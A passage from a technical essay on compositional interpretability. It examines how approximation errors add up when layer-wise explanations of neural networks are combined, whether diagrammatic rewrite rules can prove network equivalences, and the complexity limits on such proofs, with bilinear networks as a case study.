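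The method is fast enough for fairly large models because it treats one layer at a time. A check typically took 1.4 minutes on a laptop, and the largest verified autoencoder had 131,072 features. But the box at each layer comes from sampled paraphrases and need not contain everything that the earlier layers could produce. The guarantees connect only if each layer's possible outputs lie inside the next layer's box. For the layer 6 autoencoder, the boxes are still about five times too small.

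### Larger models, weaker claims

These methods differ in what they certify as much as in the size of network they can handle:

| Work | What it certifies | For which inputs | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palumbo and colleagues | Each step of an explanation usually matches the network | Random samples, with stated confidence | Small transformers |
| Gross and colleagues | A minimum accuracy | All inputs | Transformers with one attention head and no MLP |
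| Wu and colleagues | A minimum accuracy | All inputs | Networks with one hidden layer |
| Hadad and colleagues | A set of components nearly reproduces the output | Small regions around chosen images | Benchmark image classifiers |
| Anani and colleagues | A search keeps choosing the same components | Example sets that differ by a few edits | Image models and GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters |
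| Ladner and Althoff | A substitute stays within a certain distance of one layer | Boxes around sampled paraphrases | Single layers of models with 124 million to 2.6 billion parameters |

Only the first three start from a complete account of how a network computes its answers, and all three concern toy tasks. For GPT-2 and larger models, the certificates cover the stability of a search or the accuracy of a substitute for one layer. They don't show whether the chosen components compute what a researcher thinks they do.

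The sceptics are therefore right that tests and proofs do the checking. In every row, someone measured how often an explanation failed or proved an inequality about learned weights, and none of this required a string diagram. But the sceptics have no general method for verifying circuit claims in large models either. The main obstacle is that worst-case errors grow much faster than actual ones, and better notation for equations would not remove it. A categorical formalism could still help if it included error bounds and showed how to combine them without assuming the worst case at every step.

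## Whether checked parts add up to a checked network

Let $f_1, \dots, f_n$ be the functions a network's layers compute, and $g_1, \dots, g_n$ the functions an explanation assigns to them. If $f_k = g_k$ for every $k$, the explanation matches the whole network, however the layers are connected. But *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* allows each component an error of up to $\varepsilon$, and a functor alone does not determine how large the explanation's error on the whole network can be.

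### How errors grow with depth

Suppose each step of the explanation differs from its layer by at most $\varepsilon$ on any input. Let $L$ be the layers' *Lipschitz constant*, the largest factor by which a layer can stretch the difference between two inputs. Write $x_k$ for the network's activation after layer $k$, $y_k$ for the explanation's value at that point, and $e_k$ for the distance between them. The layer stretches the error it receives, and the explanation's step adds a new one:

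$$e_k \le \|f_k(x_{k-1}) - f_k(y_{k-1})\| + \|f_k(y_{k-1}) - g_k(y_{k-1})\| \le L\,e_{k-1} + \varepsilon .$$

Both start from the same input, so $e_0 = 0$, $e_1 \le \varepsilon$ and $e_2 \le \varepsilon(1 + L)$. After $n$ layers,

$$e_n \le \varepsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{n-1}).$$

With 12 layers and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound is 0.12 if $L = 1$ and about 2.57 if $L = 1.5$. In the second case, the first layer's error accounts for a third of the total. No tighter bound follows from $\varepsilon$ and $L$ alone. If every layer multiplies its input by 1.5, and every step of the explanation multiplies its input by 1.5 and adds 0.01, then on the input 0 the network returns 0 and the explanation returns about 2.57.

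Whether a bound of 2.57 is too large depends on the use. If the bound applies to each next-token score, the explanation's top token is guaranteed to match the network's only when the network's top score exceeds its second-highest by more than twice the bound. That gap must be more than 0.24 in the first case and more than about 5.15 in the second.

The next table shows how many layers a network can have before the bound exceeds 1:

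| Stretch factor $L$ | Component error 0.01 | Component error 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 layers | 1,000 layers |
| 1.1 | 25 | 48 |
| 1.5 | 9 | 15 |
| 2 | 6 | 9 |

If every component is matched ten times more closely, the network can be ten times as deep when layers do not stretch differences, but only six layers deeper when each layer stretches them by a factor of $L = 1.5$. For deep networks, the stretch factor therefore matters more than the quality of the individual explanations.

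The phrase "on any input" matters because the derivation compares $f_k$ with $g_k$ at $y_{k-1}$, a value that the explanation produces and the network may never reach. Researchers usually compare them on activations from real data. Rearranging the derivation allows this, but $L$ then has to be the stretch factor of the explanation's steps. This helps when those steps are simple functions, which are easier to analyse. But a step such as "copy the token with the highest score" has no finite $L$, because a tiny change in the scores can change which token is copied.

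### Residual connections and typical errors

A transformer layer adds its result to the residual stream, so it computes $x + F(x)$. If an explanation replaces $F$ with a function that is off by at most $\varepsilon$, the whole layer is also off by at most $\varepsilon$. But if $F$ multiplies differences between inputs by at most $\ell$, the general bound for the whole layer is $1 + \ell$, because the stream also carries the original difference forward. This factor is above 1 even when $\ell$ is small. With $\ell = 0.1$, the error bound for 12 layers is 0.21, and with $\ell = 0.5$ it is the 2.57 from before. The smallest GPT-2 has 24 such steps (12 attention layers and 12 MLP layers), and with $\ell = 0.5$ its bound is about 337.

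The actual error may be far smaller. If $F(x) = -0.5x$, the layer returns $0.5x$ and halves every difference, so errors of 0.01 per layer never add up to more than 0.02. Someone who knows only that $F$ stretches differences by a factor of at most 0.5 would still calculate a bound of 2.57 for 12 layers. The direction of stretching matters too. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Each has $L = 2$, so multiplying the factors gives 4, but together the two layers return their input unchanged.

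Errors can also cancel. If 12 errors of 0.01 have independent random signs and every layer multiplies the incoming error by 1, the total is typically about 0.035 instead of 0.12. If every layer multiplies it by 1.5, the total is typically about 1.2 instead of 2.57. Cancellation helps less in the second case because the earliest errors dominate the sum.

Attention makes even $L$ hard to bound. Suppose a head at a position holding the number $x$ attends to two earlier positions holding $r$ and $-r$, with scores $xr$ and $-xr$. Its output is $r\tanh(xr)$, which has slope $r^2$ at $x = 0$. Small differences near $x = 0$ therefore stay about the same size when $r = 1$ and grow about a hundredfold when $r = 10$. A useful bound has to restrict activations to a limited range, which requires a proof that each layer's outputs stay within the range assumed for the next layer. The boxes in Ladner and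 Althoff's layer-by-layer certificates did not yet meet this condition, and Gross and colleagues found the gap between worst-case and actual errors in a model with only one layer.

### Categories with distances

A standard way to handle approximate equality in category theory is to use a kind of *enriched* category in which any two processes with the same input and output types have a distance. Replacing both of two consecutive processes then changes the result by at most the sum of the distances between each process and its replacement. Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, applied this to models that researchers simplify in stages. They argue that if someone simplifies a model $M$ to $M'$ and then $M'$ to $M''$, the errors of the two steps should limit the total error.

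*Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how badly one probability distribution predicts samples from another, does not behave this way. It averages the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. In Rischel and Weichwald's example, two air conditioners affect the temperature of a room. $M'$ leaves out the influence of one, and $M''$ leaves out both. When someone turns both to their highest setting, the divergence is 0.22 between $M$ and $M'$ and 0.39 between $M'$ and $M''$, but 1.52 between $M$ and $M''$. The chance of a temperature above the lowest value is 39% under $M$ and about 1% under $M''$. (The paper prints 0.01%, but its formulas give 1.2%.) Rischel and Weichwald also prove that the divergence across two steps can be arbitrarily large even when the divergence at each step is arbitrarily small.

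They therefore use the *Jensen–Shannon distance*. Imagine tossing a fair coin to choose between two distributions and then drawing a sample from the chosen one. The distance is the square root of the number of bits that the sample reveals about the coin. For two random processes, one takes the input on which they differ most. Rischel and Weichwald prove that

$$d(f_1 \circ g_1,\; f_2 \circ g_2) \le d(f_1, f_2) + d(g_1, g_2).$$

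They then define the error of an abstraction. For each intervention on the simple model, they carry out a corresponding intervention on the detailed model, translate the outcome, and measure its distance from the simple model's prediction. The error is the largest such distance. Their main theorem is that when abstractions are applied in succession, the overall error is at most the sum of the errors of the steps. For the air conditioners, the steps have errors of 0.20 and 0.22, and the overall error is 0.37.

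No stretch factor appears because processing a sample cannot add information about the coin. But this also makes the distance a poor fit for the inside of a neural network. On the input 0.5, the two-neuron network from the first section returns 0.49 and its explanation returns 0.5. A single sample distinguishes them, so the distance is 1, the largest possible value. It would also be 1 if the network had returned a million. The distance makes more sense for next-token probabilities, which form a distribution over a finite list.

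Rischel and Weichwald also discuss the *Wasserstein distance*, which takes the size of a difference into account. With this distance, errors add only if every process is *short*, meaning that $L$ is at most 1. Multiplying distances after layer $k$ by $L^{n-k}$ always makes every layer short. The error of layer $k$ then becomes $\varepsilon L^{n-k}$, and these errors sum to the same bound as before, so the enriched category helps organize the calculation but does not improve the bound.

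The theorem about successive abstractions looks more useful for interpretability. Researchers often replace a network with a sparse substitute and then describe the substitute in a few sentences. If the first stage changes the next-token distribution by at most 0.05 and the second by at most 0.1, the total change is at most 0.15, however many layers the network has. But researchers have to establish both bounds for the whole model, so they can't get this result by checking the parts separately. Rischel and Weichwald developed the theory for finite causal models and did not apply it to a trained network. Lorenz and Tull cite their work for its treatment of error bounds.

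### Equations with an error attached

Lobbia, Różowski and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitative Monoidal Algebra*, build distances into the rules for string diagrams. They write $s =_\varepsilon t$ when two diagrams differ by at most $\varepsilon$. Their rule for sequences is that if $f =_\varepsilon f'$ and $g =_\delta g'$, then

$$g \circ f \;=_{\varepsilon + \delta}\; g' \circ f' .$$

For processes side by side, users can choose a rule that adds the errors or one that takes the larger. Lobbia and colleagues prove a completeness theorem, which says that these rules are enough to derive any approximate equation that holds in every model of a set of axioms. Joyal and Street's theorem provides a similar result for exact equations. In both cases, general axioms do not imply facts about a particular trained network, such as that a layer is within 0.01 of its explanation.

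Their second main theorem concerns *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two random processes assign to any event. They give axioms from which one can derive the exact distance between any two random processes on finite sets. A small example shows why the error bound for processes run in sequence has to add their errors rather than take the larger one. The first process always produces heads, and its approximation produces heads half the time. The second process keeps heads and tosses again on tails, while its approximation tosses again on heads and keeps tails. Each approximation has an error of 0.5. In sequence, the original processes always produce heads and the approximations produce heads a quarter of the time, so the combined error is 0.75, which is more than either error but less than their sum.

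For two processes side by side, this theory takes the larger of their errors, because it assumes the input selects one of them. Attention heads all run at once and the layer adds their outputs, so their errors can add up. If each of 12 heads is off by 0.01, the layer can be off by 0.12. Over 12 such layers, the error bound is 1.44 for $L = 1$ and about 31 for $L = 1.5$.

Like Rischel and Weichwald, Lobbia and colleagues require that composition not enlarge distances. They call their examples a proof of concept and leave machine learning to future work. They also leave open how a diagram could include distances between the values on its input and output wires. A diagram of a neural network would need these distances, because its wires carry vectors and it matters how far apart those vectors are.

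The bookkeeping is not the hard part, however. We can give each box two numbers, a stretch factor and an error, and combine them by the rule

$$(L_2, \varepsilon_2) \circ (L_1, \varepsilon_1) = (L_2 L_1,\; \varepsilon_2 + L_2\,\varepsilon_1).$$

When two branches add their outputs, both numbers add. A residual layer therefore combines a bare wire, $(1, 0)$, with a box, $(\ell, \varepsilon)$, to give $(1 + \ell, \varepsilon)$, and putting $n$ of these layers in sequence gives the bound derived above. A programmer could attach the same two numbers to lines of code. *Graded String Diagrams with Applications in Probabilistic Reasoning* (Sarkis and Zanasi, 2025) formalizes diagrams whose boxes carry labels that combine when the boxes do. But those labels stand for parameters, such as choices left open in a random process, and they combine the same way in sequence and in parallel, whereas stretch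 factors combine differently in the two cases.

### Errors measured in bits

A diagram calculus with more practical error rules comes from agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealized agents. A *Bayes net* is a diagram of random variables in which arrows show which variables directly depend on which. *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) treats each diagram as a claim about a fixed distribution $P$, rather than using it to define a distribution, as is usual. The claim's error is the KL divergence between $P$ and the distribution that the diagram implies. This error is a sum with one term per variable. Each term is the average number of bits lost by predicting that variable from its parents in the diagram instead of from all earlier variables.

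Their *Frankenstein rule* combines two diagrams. It requires an ordering of the variables in which no arrow in either diagram points backwards. For each variable, one may then take the incoming arrows from whichever diagram one likes. Here is an invented example with three variables:

| Variable | Parent in diagram 1 | Bits lost | Parent in diagram 2 | Bits lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | none | 0 | none | 0 |
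| $X_2$ | $X_1$ | 0 | none | 0.15 |
| $X_3$ | $X_1$ | 0.20 | $X_2$ | 0.02 |

Taking $X_2$ from diagram 1 and $X_3$ from diagram 2 gives the chain $X_1 \to X_2 \to X_3$. The simple form of the rule bounds its error by the sum of the two diagrams' errors, 0.20 + 0.17 = 0.37 bits. This bound holds because the sum contains every term from both diagrams, the new diagram uses only one term per variable, and no term is negative. Someone who knows the separate terms can add only those the new diagram uses, which gives 0.02 bits. The calculus therefore shows that the combined diagram is better than either original.

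KL divergence works here because every error is measured against the same distribution. It failed for the air conditioners because Rischel and Weichwald compared $M$ with $M'$ and then $M'$ with $M''$, so the reference changed between steps.

Another rule, the *stitching rule*, joins a diagram of $X$ and $Y$ to a diagram of $Y$ and $Z$, such as separate models of a control system and its environment that share the sensors and actuators. Besides some conditions on the arrows, the rule requires a further claim, that $X$ and $Z$ interact only through $Y$. The error of the joined diagram is at most the sum of the two diagrams' errors and the error in that claim. Two researchers who had each checked half of a network would therefore still have to check how the halves interact. In a transformer, the residual stream can carry information past whatever features they choose as $Y$, so the error in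 that claim could easily be the largest of the three.

A later addition to the post, the *bookkeeping theorem*, comes closest to what the categorical view needs. If every distribution that exactly satisfies one diagram also satisfies a second, then any distribution that satisfies the first to within $\varepsilon$ satisfies the second to within $\varepsilon$. A proof for the exact case therefore also covers the approximate case. The theorem covers several rules that Wentworth and Lorell had listed separately, mostly without proof. Another rule on their list, which allowed reversing the arrow between $X$ and $Y$ in the chain $Z \to X \to Y$, was wrong. The resulting diagram implies that $Y$ and $Z$ are independent, which is false if all three variables are copies of one coin toss.

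Wentworth and Lorell value the diagrams because the proofs are easy to read and error bounds follow automatically. Their main application is a proof about two agents that model the same $n$ observations with different hidden variables. The observations are independent given the first agent's variable, and the second agent's variable can be recovered even if any one observation is missing. They prove that the first variable then accounts for the whole relationship between the second and the observations. The proof stitches together a diagram for each observation, then combines the results. If every starting claim is off by 0.01 bits, the simple rules give an error bound of 0.03 bits per observation, or 0.3 bits for ten.

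Some researchers would like a version in string diagrams, which show in one picture how information flows and which parts cannot influence each other. In the comments on the post, one of them reported deriving the joint independence rule from the general rules of Markov categories, but expected to have to assume the Frankenstein rule separately. So the calculus with the most convenient error rules does not yet have a complete categorical derivation.

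Its errors are averages over a distribution, which suit typical behaviour better than worst-case distances do. But averages can hide rare failures, and the rules don't cover interventions. Wentworth and Lorell point out that a chain with every arrow reversed can still describe the same distribution, although interventions on the two chains would have different effects. Like the Jensen–Shannon distance, an error measured in bits can also be large when the numerical difference is tiny. If a network computes $h + 0.001a$ from two continuous variables, the claim that its output depends only on $h$ has an infinite error, however small the coefficient of $a$. To apply the rules to activations, researchers would have to round them or add noise, and the results would depend on the amount of rounding or noise.

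### What would count as success

If every part matches its description exactly, so does the whole network, at any depth. If the matches are approximate, each calculus gives a useful total error only under conditions that trained networks may not meet. Errors measured as distances add up slowly if $L$ is close to 1, but residual layers don't guarantee this in general. Measuring error in bits removes the condition on $L$, and the total still grows slowly, but this works only for claims about a fixed distribution.

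A fairly small experiment could show whether the problem is serious in practice. Researchers would take a trained model with an explanation for each of its 12 layers, replace one layer at a time with its explanation, and measure how much the top token's lead changes. They would then replace all 12 layers at once. If each single replacement changes the lead by 0.02 and the joint replacement changes it by 0.2, the errors are roughly additive on those inputs. If the joint replacement changes it by 3, checking the parts has revealed little about the whole. The experiment needs 13 modified runs per input and no category theory, but it would not give a guarantee.

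To support the categorical view, a result would have to cover a trained transformer with several layers, including MLPs, and a set of inputs too large to try one by one. Researchers would have to prove an error bound for each component over every activation that can reach it, combine the bounds by the rules of the calculus, and get a total smaller than half the lead of the top token. The combined proof should also give a tighter bound or take less compute than running an ordinary verification program on the whole network, since otherwise dividing the network into parts would gain nothing. None of the frameworks in this section has produced such a result. The most promising route is probably to track the direction and sign of each error as well as its size, because a single stretch factor per layer discards the information needed to show that errors cancel.

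## Whether equations between networks can be proved by diagram

Exact equations between a network and its explanation would keep errors from accumulating. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* treats changes to a diagram as a way to prove such equations. Its syntactic refinements replace a box with a diagram that computes the same function, so someone has to show that the two functions are the same.

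*Diagram rewriting* is the standard method. A rewrite rule is an equation between two small diagrams with the same input and output wires. Wherever one side occurs inside a larger diagram, anyone may replace it with the other side and leave the rest alone. A chain of such steps is a proof. For example, suppose one rule lets doubling move past ReLU, and another lets doubling followed by halving become a bare wire. Two steps then give:

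```
 ──[ ×2 ]──[ ReLU ]──[ ×½ ]──
 ──[ ReLU ]──[ ×2 ]──[ ×½ ]──
 ──[ ReLU ]──
```

This proves that doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged.

A set of rules is *sound* if it proves only true equations, and *complete* if it proves every true equation between diagrams in the language. Joyal and Street's theorem is a completeness result for equations that hold whatever the boxes mean. If the box labelled ReLU must stand for the ReLU function, more equations are true, and proving them takes more rules. The two rules above are sound but far from complete. For instance, they cannot prove that ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x, the exact version of the two-neuron network from the first section.

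### Proving the ReLU equation

The ordinary proof checks positive and negative inputs separately. To turn it into a rewrite, the diagrams have to be able to express cases. Boisseau and Piedeleu (2021), in *Graphical Piecewise-Linear Algebra*, supply a language that can. Its diagrams stand for relations, which are sets of allowed combinations of values, instead of functions. The basic pieces copy a value, add values, multiply by a constant, supply the number 1, or require one value to be at least as large as another. A *union* of two diagrams allows whatever either of them allows. ReLU, with input $x$ and output $y$, is then a union of two linear pieces:

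$$(x \ge 0 \text{ and } y = x) \;\cup\; (x \le 0 \text{ and } y = 0).$$

The equation to prove looks like this, where the dot copies and the circle adds:

```
      ┌──────────[ ReLU ]──────────┐
 x ───●                            ○─── y      =      x ─────── y
      └──[ −1 ]──[ ReLU ]──[ −1 ]──┘
```

We replace each ReLU box with its union and move the unions to the outside, which the rules permit. Two boxes with two cases each give four diagrams:

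| Upper branch | Lower branch, before the final −1 | Combined |
|---|---|---|
| $x \ge 0$, gives $x$ | $x \ge 0$, gives 0 | $x \ge 0$ and $y = x$ |
| $x \le 0$, gives 0 | $x \le 0$, gives $-x$ | $x \le 0$ and $y = x$ |
| $x \ge 0$, gives $x$ | $x \le 0$, gives $-x$ | $x = 0$ and $y = 0$ |
| $x \le 0$, gives 0 | $x \ge 0$, gives 0 | $x = 0$ and $y = 0$ |

The last two rows allow nothing that the other two don't, so we can drop them. The remaining two differ only in the condition on $x$. Every number is at least zero or at most zero (an axiom called *totality*), so the two conditions together cover every $x$. This leaves $y = x$, which is a bare wire. The rewrite is the same case split as before, written as a rule about diagrams.

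This equation lets two neurons in a ReLU layer pass a number on unchanged. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) uses it to replace neurons that have no activation function.

Boisseau and Piedeleu prove that their rules are complete. Totality is the only axiom they had to add to existing rules for linear inequalities. Their theorem also covers inclusions, where one diagram allows only combinations that another also allows. The earlier bound is an inclusion of this kind, since it places the trained two-neuron network inside a strip within 0.02 of $y = x$ for inputs between −1 and 1. Both the network and the strip are piecewise-linear relations, so the rules can derive the bound, which is the kind of inequality that the sceptics rely on.

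Boisseau and Piedeleu wanted to reason about electronic components such as diodes. They note that their language can represent every ReLU network, but leave equational reasoning about such networks to future work. They also concede that large diagrams can be prohibitive to work with. Splitting every ReLU into two cases gives about a million diagrams for 20 neurons and about $10^{90}$ for 300. Many of these would be empty, but someone would still have to rule them out.

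### Complete rules for other kinds of network

Boolean circuits, whose wires carry only 0 or 1, have had complete rules since Claude Shannon applied Boolean algebra to switching circuits. Any formula can be rewritten as a list of the inputs that make it true, and two circuits compute the same function exactly when their lists match. With 30 inputs, the list can have about a billion entries. For circuits that add and multiply numbers, the ordinary rules of algebra are complete. Two circuits can be compared by multiplying out the brackets and collecting terms, which turns $(x+y)(x-y)$ into $x^2 - y^2$, but a product of 20 brackets with two terms each can produce over a million terms. Researchers are still finding complete rules for new diagram languages; *The Tensor-Plus Calculus* (2025) gives them for diagrams with numbers from any semiring, a system with addition and multiplication but not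 necessarily subtraction.

The most direct result on neural networks comes from Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*. They translate ReLU networks into a logic whose truth values range from 0 to 1. Its three operations are

$$x \oplus y = \min(1, x+y), \qquad x \odot y = \max(0, x+y-1), \qquad \neg x = 1 - x .$$

One of their examples is a network that computes

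$$(x \odot y) \oplus \big((\neg x \odot y) \odot (x \odot \neg y)\big).$$

The axioms let us reorder the second part as $(x \odot \neg x) \odot (y \odot \neg y)$. Since $x \odot \neg x$ is always 0, the whole second part is 0 and can be pruned, leaving $x \odot y$. The proof covers every input between 0 and 1. For example, both networks give 0.5 when $x = 0.9$ and $y = 0.6$.

A 1950s theorem by C. C. Chang says that the axioms prove every true equation in this logic. Zhang and Bölcskei use it to show that two ReLU networks with whole-number weights compute the same function on inputs between 0 and 1 exactly when the axioms turn one into the other. They extend this to arbitrary real weights and any bounded box of inputs, provided the networks meet a mild non-degeneracy condition. Some of these equations change the number of layers. For instance,

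$$\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1),$$

where the left side has two hidden layers and the right side has one. Rescaling or reordering neurons within a layer could never establish this. Networks with tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, are simpler. Earlier work by Vlačić and Bölcskei showed that all their redundancy comes from reordering neurons and from the identity tanh(t) = −tanh(−t).

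This is strong evidence that equations between nonlinear networks can have complete rules, but weaker evidence for string diagrams, because Zhang and Bölcskei attach logical formulas to the nodes of a graph. They compare their method with string diagrams but note that their derivations, unlike those with string diagrams, may pass through graphs that do not correspond to any network. Chang's theorem also guarantees that a derivation is finite but gives no useful limit on its length.

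None of these rule sets covers a standard transformer, because softmax needs exponentials and division, and layer normalization needs division and a square root. Individual sound rules are easy to find. For example, adding the same number to every score leaves softmax's output unchanged, so (0, ln 3) and (1, 1 + ln 3) both give (0.25, 0.75). Abbott and Zardini's laws also apply to softmax, but they treat it as a box that could hold any deterministic function, so they cannot prove anything that depends on what softmax computes. In tensor diagrams, Taylor's bubbles mark where the same limit applies.

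It is hard to guarantee that an algorithm exists that can always decide whether two networks built from softmax, layer normalization and ReLU are equal. Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved in the 1990s that an algorithm can decide statements about real numbers and exponentials if Schanuel's conjecture in number theory is true. Such an algorithm could still be far too slow to use.

### Why no notation makes every proof short

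Equality between ReLU networks with one hidden layer can be decided quickly with a method from *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025). Each neuron puts a kink in the function where it switches on or off. The method groups neurons that switch at the same place and checks whether their kinks cancel. In the two-neuron network, both neurons switch at zero. With output weights of 1 and −1, the slope is 1 on both sides, so the kink disappears. With 0.98 and −1.01, the slope is 1.01 on the left and 0.98 on the right, so the network cannot equal $x$. Two networks can be compared by applying this check to their difference. If no kinks remain, the difference is a linear function plus a constant, and evaluating it at a few points is enough to tell whether it is zero.

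With two or more hidden layers, the same paper proves that the problem is *coNP-complete*. The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Take the puzzle "$x_1$ is false, and at least one of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is true". For each condition, a ReLU in the first hidden layer gives 0 if an assignment of 0s and 1s meets it and 1 if not:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2).$$

The second hidden layer subtracts these penalties from a small positive number and applies another ReLU. Additional neurons subtract a penalty for values other than 0 and 1. The output is positive at (0, 1), the assignment that solves the puzzle, and zero at the other three. If a puzzle has no solution, its network outputs zero everywhere. Deciding whether such a network equals the zero network is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether a puzzle is unsolvable.

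Probably no proof system can give every true equation between ReLU networks a reasonably short proof that a computer can check quickly. If one could, then for any kind of puzzle whose solutions are quick to check, every unsolvable instance would have a short proof that it is unsolvable. NP would then equal coNP, which most experts doubt. This argument doesn't depend on the form of the proofs, so it applies equally to diagrams, formulas and code.

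*Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) proves that deciding whether two ReLU networks are approximately equal, meaning that their outputs always stay within a given tolerance of each other, is also coNP-complete. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) repairs a gap in that proof.

These are worst-case results, and a particular pair of networks may be much easier to check. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) gives a fast test for networks with two hidden layers if the architecture has a suitable bottleneck and the weights avoid special coincidences. Without the bottleneck, the general problem is again coNP-hard, and the paper argues that excluding these coincidences would probably not make it easy.

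Tensor diagrams have a similar problem. *Contracting* a diagram means computing all the sums its joined wires represent. *A Block Belief-Propagation Algorithm for the Contraction of Tensor-Networks* (2026) notes that contracting an arbitrary diagram is *#P-hard*, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logic puzzle. Even finding the best order for the sums is NP-hard. The shape of the diagram matters more than the size of its parts. *Nonstabilizerness of quantum tensor network states is intractable in two dimensions* (2026) cites a proof that contraction remains #P-hard for flat grids whose connecting wires take only two values.

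*Hand-waving and Interpretive Dance* (2016), a course on tensor networks, explains why contracting a diagram can be hard by placing a tensor at each corner of a graph and another on each edge. For example, suppose each corner tensor is 1 if all its legs carry the same colour and 0 otherwise, and each edge tensor is 0 if its two ends have the same colour and 1 if they differ. Contracting the diagram then counts the ways to colour the graph so that neighbours differ. For a triangle and three colours, the answer is 6. Nobody knows a fast way to count the colourings of a large graph, although the diagram is easy to draw.

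Running a network on one input avoids this difficulty because the computer evaluates the layers in order. The difficulty can arise when researchers combine weights without fixing an input, as a proof about all inputs often requires. Tree-shaped diagrams are much easier to contract than grids or tangles.

### Networks designed to fit the notation

If nonlinear functions are the obstacle, one can train networks that do without them. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, studied MLPs that multiply two linear maps of the input, entry by entry, instead of applying ReLU:

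$$g(x) = (Wx) \odot (Vx).$$

Here $\odot$ means ordinary multiplication of matching entries. The output is not linear in $x$, but it is a sum of products of two input entries, so a tensor with three legs describes the layer exactly. For any chosen output direction, such as the score for the digit 5, the tensor gives a symmetric matrix $Q$. Its eigenvectors $v_i$ and eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ then split the output into separate terms:

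$$x^\top Q x = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_i \cdot x)^2 .$$

Suppose a neuron computes $(x_1 + x_2)(x_1 - x_2)$. Multiplying out gives $x_1^2 - x_2^2$, so the matrix of this quadratic form has eigenvectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), with eigenvalues 1 and −1. On the input (3, 2), both expressions give 5. The same calculation with a trained layer's learned weights proves an equality that holds for every input. ReLU layers seldom allow a useful proof of this kind.

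Pearce and colleagues applied this to small image classifiers. For handwritten digits, the most important eigenvectors looked like pen strokes or whole digits, and for clothing they looked like edge detectors. Only a small fraction of the eigenvalues mattered, and keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. Networks trained separately had similar leading eigenvectors. In networks trained without added noise, some eigenvectors were concentrated on stray pixels near the edges of the image, which is a sign of overfitting. The researchers found this without running any test images.

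Pearce and colleagues also tried a puzzle from an interpretability competition, in which a classifier answers "true" if an image resembles either a particular picture of a 1 or its negative. Earlier solvers had needed the training data and a hint. In a bilinear network trained on the same task, one eigenvector contained the hidden picture. The result is impressive, but the method would not have worked on the competition's original network. In a language model, they found a small circuit that reverses the sentiment of the predicted next word after "not". They needed sparse autoencoders to supply the features, so the weights alone were not enough.

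The equation proves that the terms add up to the output, but not that an eigenvector "detects the top stroke of a 5", a label that comes from looking at a picture. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), an earlier account of the method, found digit eigenvectors that combined different orientations of the same digit. It also warns that the number of first-layer eigenvectors grows exponentially with the number of layers.

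Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) studied deeper networks in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*. Their *χ-nets* stack bilinear layers, each of which needs two copies of its input. No linear map can copy every vector, so the paper unfolds the network into a tree that takes separate copies of the original input. Three layers require eight copies. With hidden vectors of 256 entries, the full tensor for one output would have $256^8$ entries, about 18 quintillion. The tree keeps the calculations manageable by storing one tensor per layer and reusing it.

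Researchers trained a three-layer χ-net to recognize house numbers in street photographs, then used an algorithm to find unimportant dimensions and removed about 70% of all dimensions without any loss of accuracy. In the first two layers, about 90% of the weight (measured by norm) was in interactions with a constant, so these layers were almost linear. This let the researchers trace features from the last layer back to the image, where they looked like digits.

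The algorithm also has an error bound that combines its local steps into a guarantee for the whole network. The unfolded tree for three layers has 15 places where the algorithm can cut dimensions. If each cut removes at most a share $\varepsilon^2/15$ of the squared norm there, the tensor for the whole network changes by at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its norm. The categorical view is meant to provide this sort of result, and Dooms and colleagues support their algorithm with diagrammatic proofs. But the norm of a tensor is an indirect measure of what the network does. The tensor acts on eight copies of the input, so if the input vector has length 2, a change in the tensor can be magnified up to $2^8 = 256$ times in the output. Dooms and colleagues leave a bound on the network's loss to future work.

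In the paper's own results, χ-nets were slightly less accurate than ordinary networks, although the abstract says they "retain equal accuracy". With one to four layers, χ-nets got 83.8% to 86.5% of the house numbers right, 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points less than ReLU networks of the same depth. For language models, Pearce and colleagues report equal loss for the same training time and slightly higher loss for the same amount of data. Dooms and colleagues put the difference in data efficiency at about 6%. These differences are small given that the weights can be analysed exactly.

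Attention can be made polynomial too. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) uses a version without softmax, whose output is a polynomial of degree 5 in its input. Combining this attention with bilinear MLPs and a residual stream gives a complete transformer. Citing several earlier experiments, the paper reports that such models perform comparably to standard transformers on language tasks. It proposes comparing networks through their tensors, which can be done without writing out the tensor for a whole network.

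Polynomial networks also make equality much easier to test. A three-layer χ-net is a polynomial of degree at most 8. If two such networks differ, and each entry of an input is drawn at random from a million values, the chance that their outputs match is at most 8 in a million, by the Schwartz–Zippel lemma. Comparing the outputs on one random input, in exact arithmetic, is therefore nearly conclusive, and a few more inputs remove any practical doubt. Two ReLU networks, by contrast, can agree everywhere except in a tiny region that random inputs almost never reach. The test works because χ-nets are polynomials, and it needs no diagrams.

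Most language models in use are not polynomial. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) points out that their MLPs usually apply a nonlinear function to one of the two factors, so no bilinear tensor can represent the layer. It concludes that researchers have to train bilinear models from scratch, which seems too pessimistic because *Weight-based Decomposition* reports converting language models to bilinear layers by further training, with the loss expected of a model trained that way from the start. Both methods produce a new network, and a proof about it does not automatically apply to the original.

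### Proofs that a computer checks

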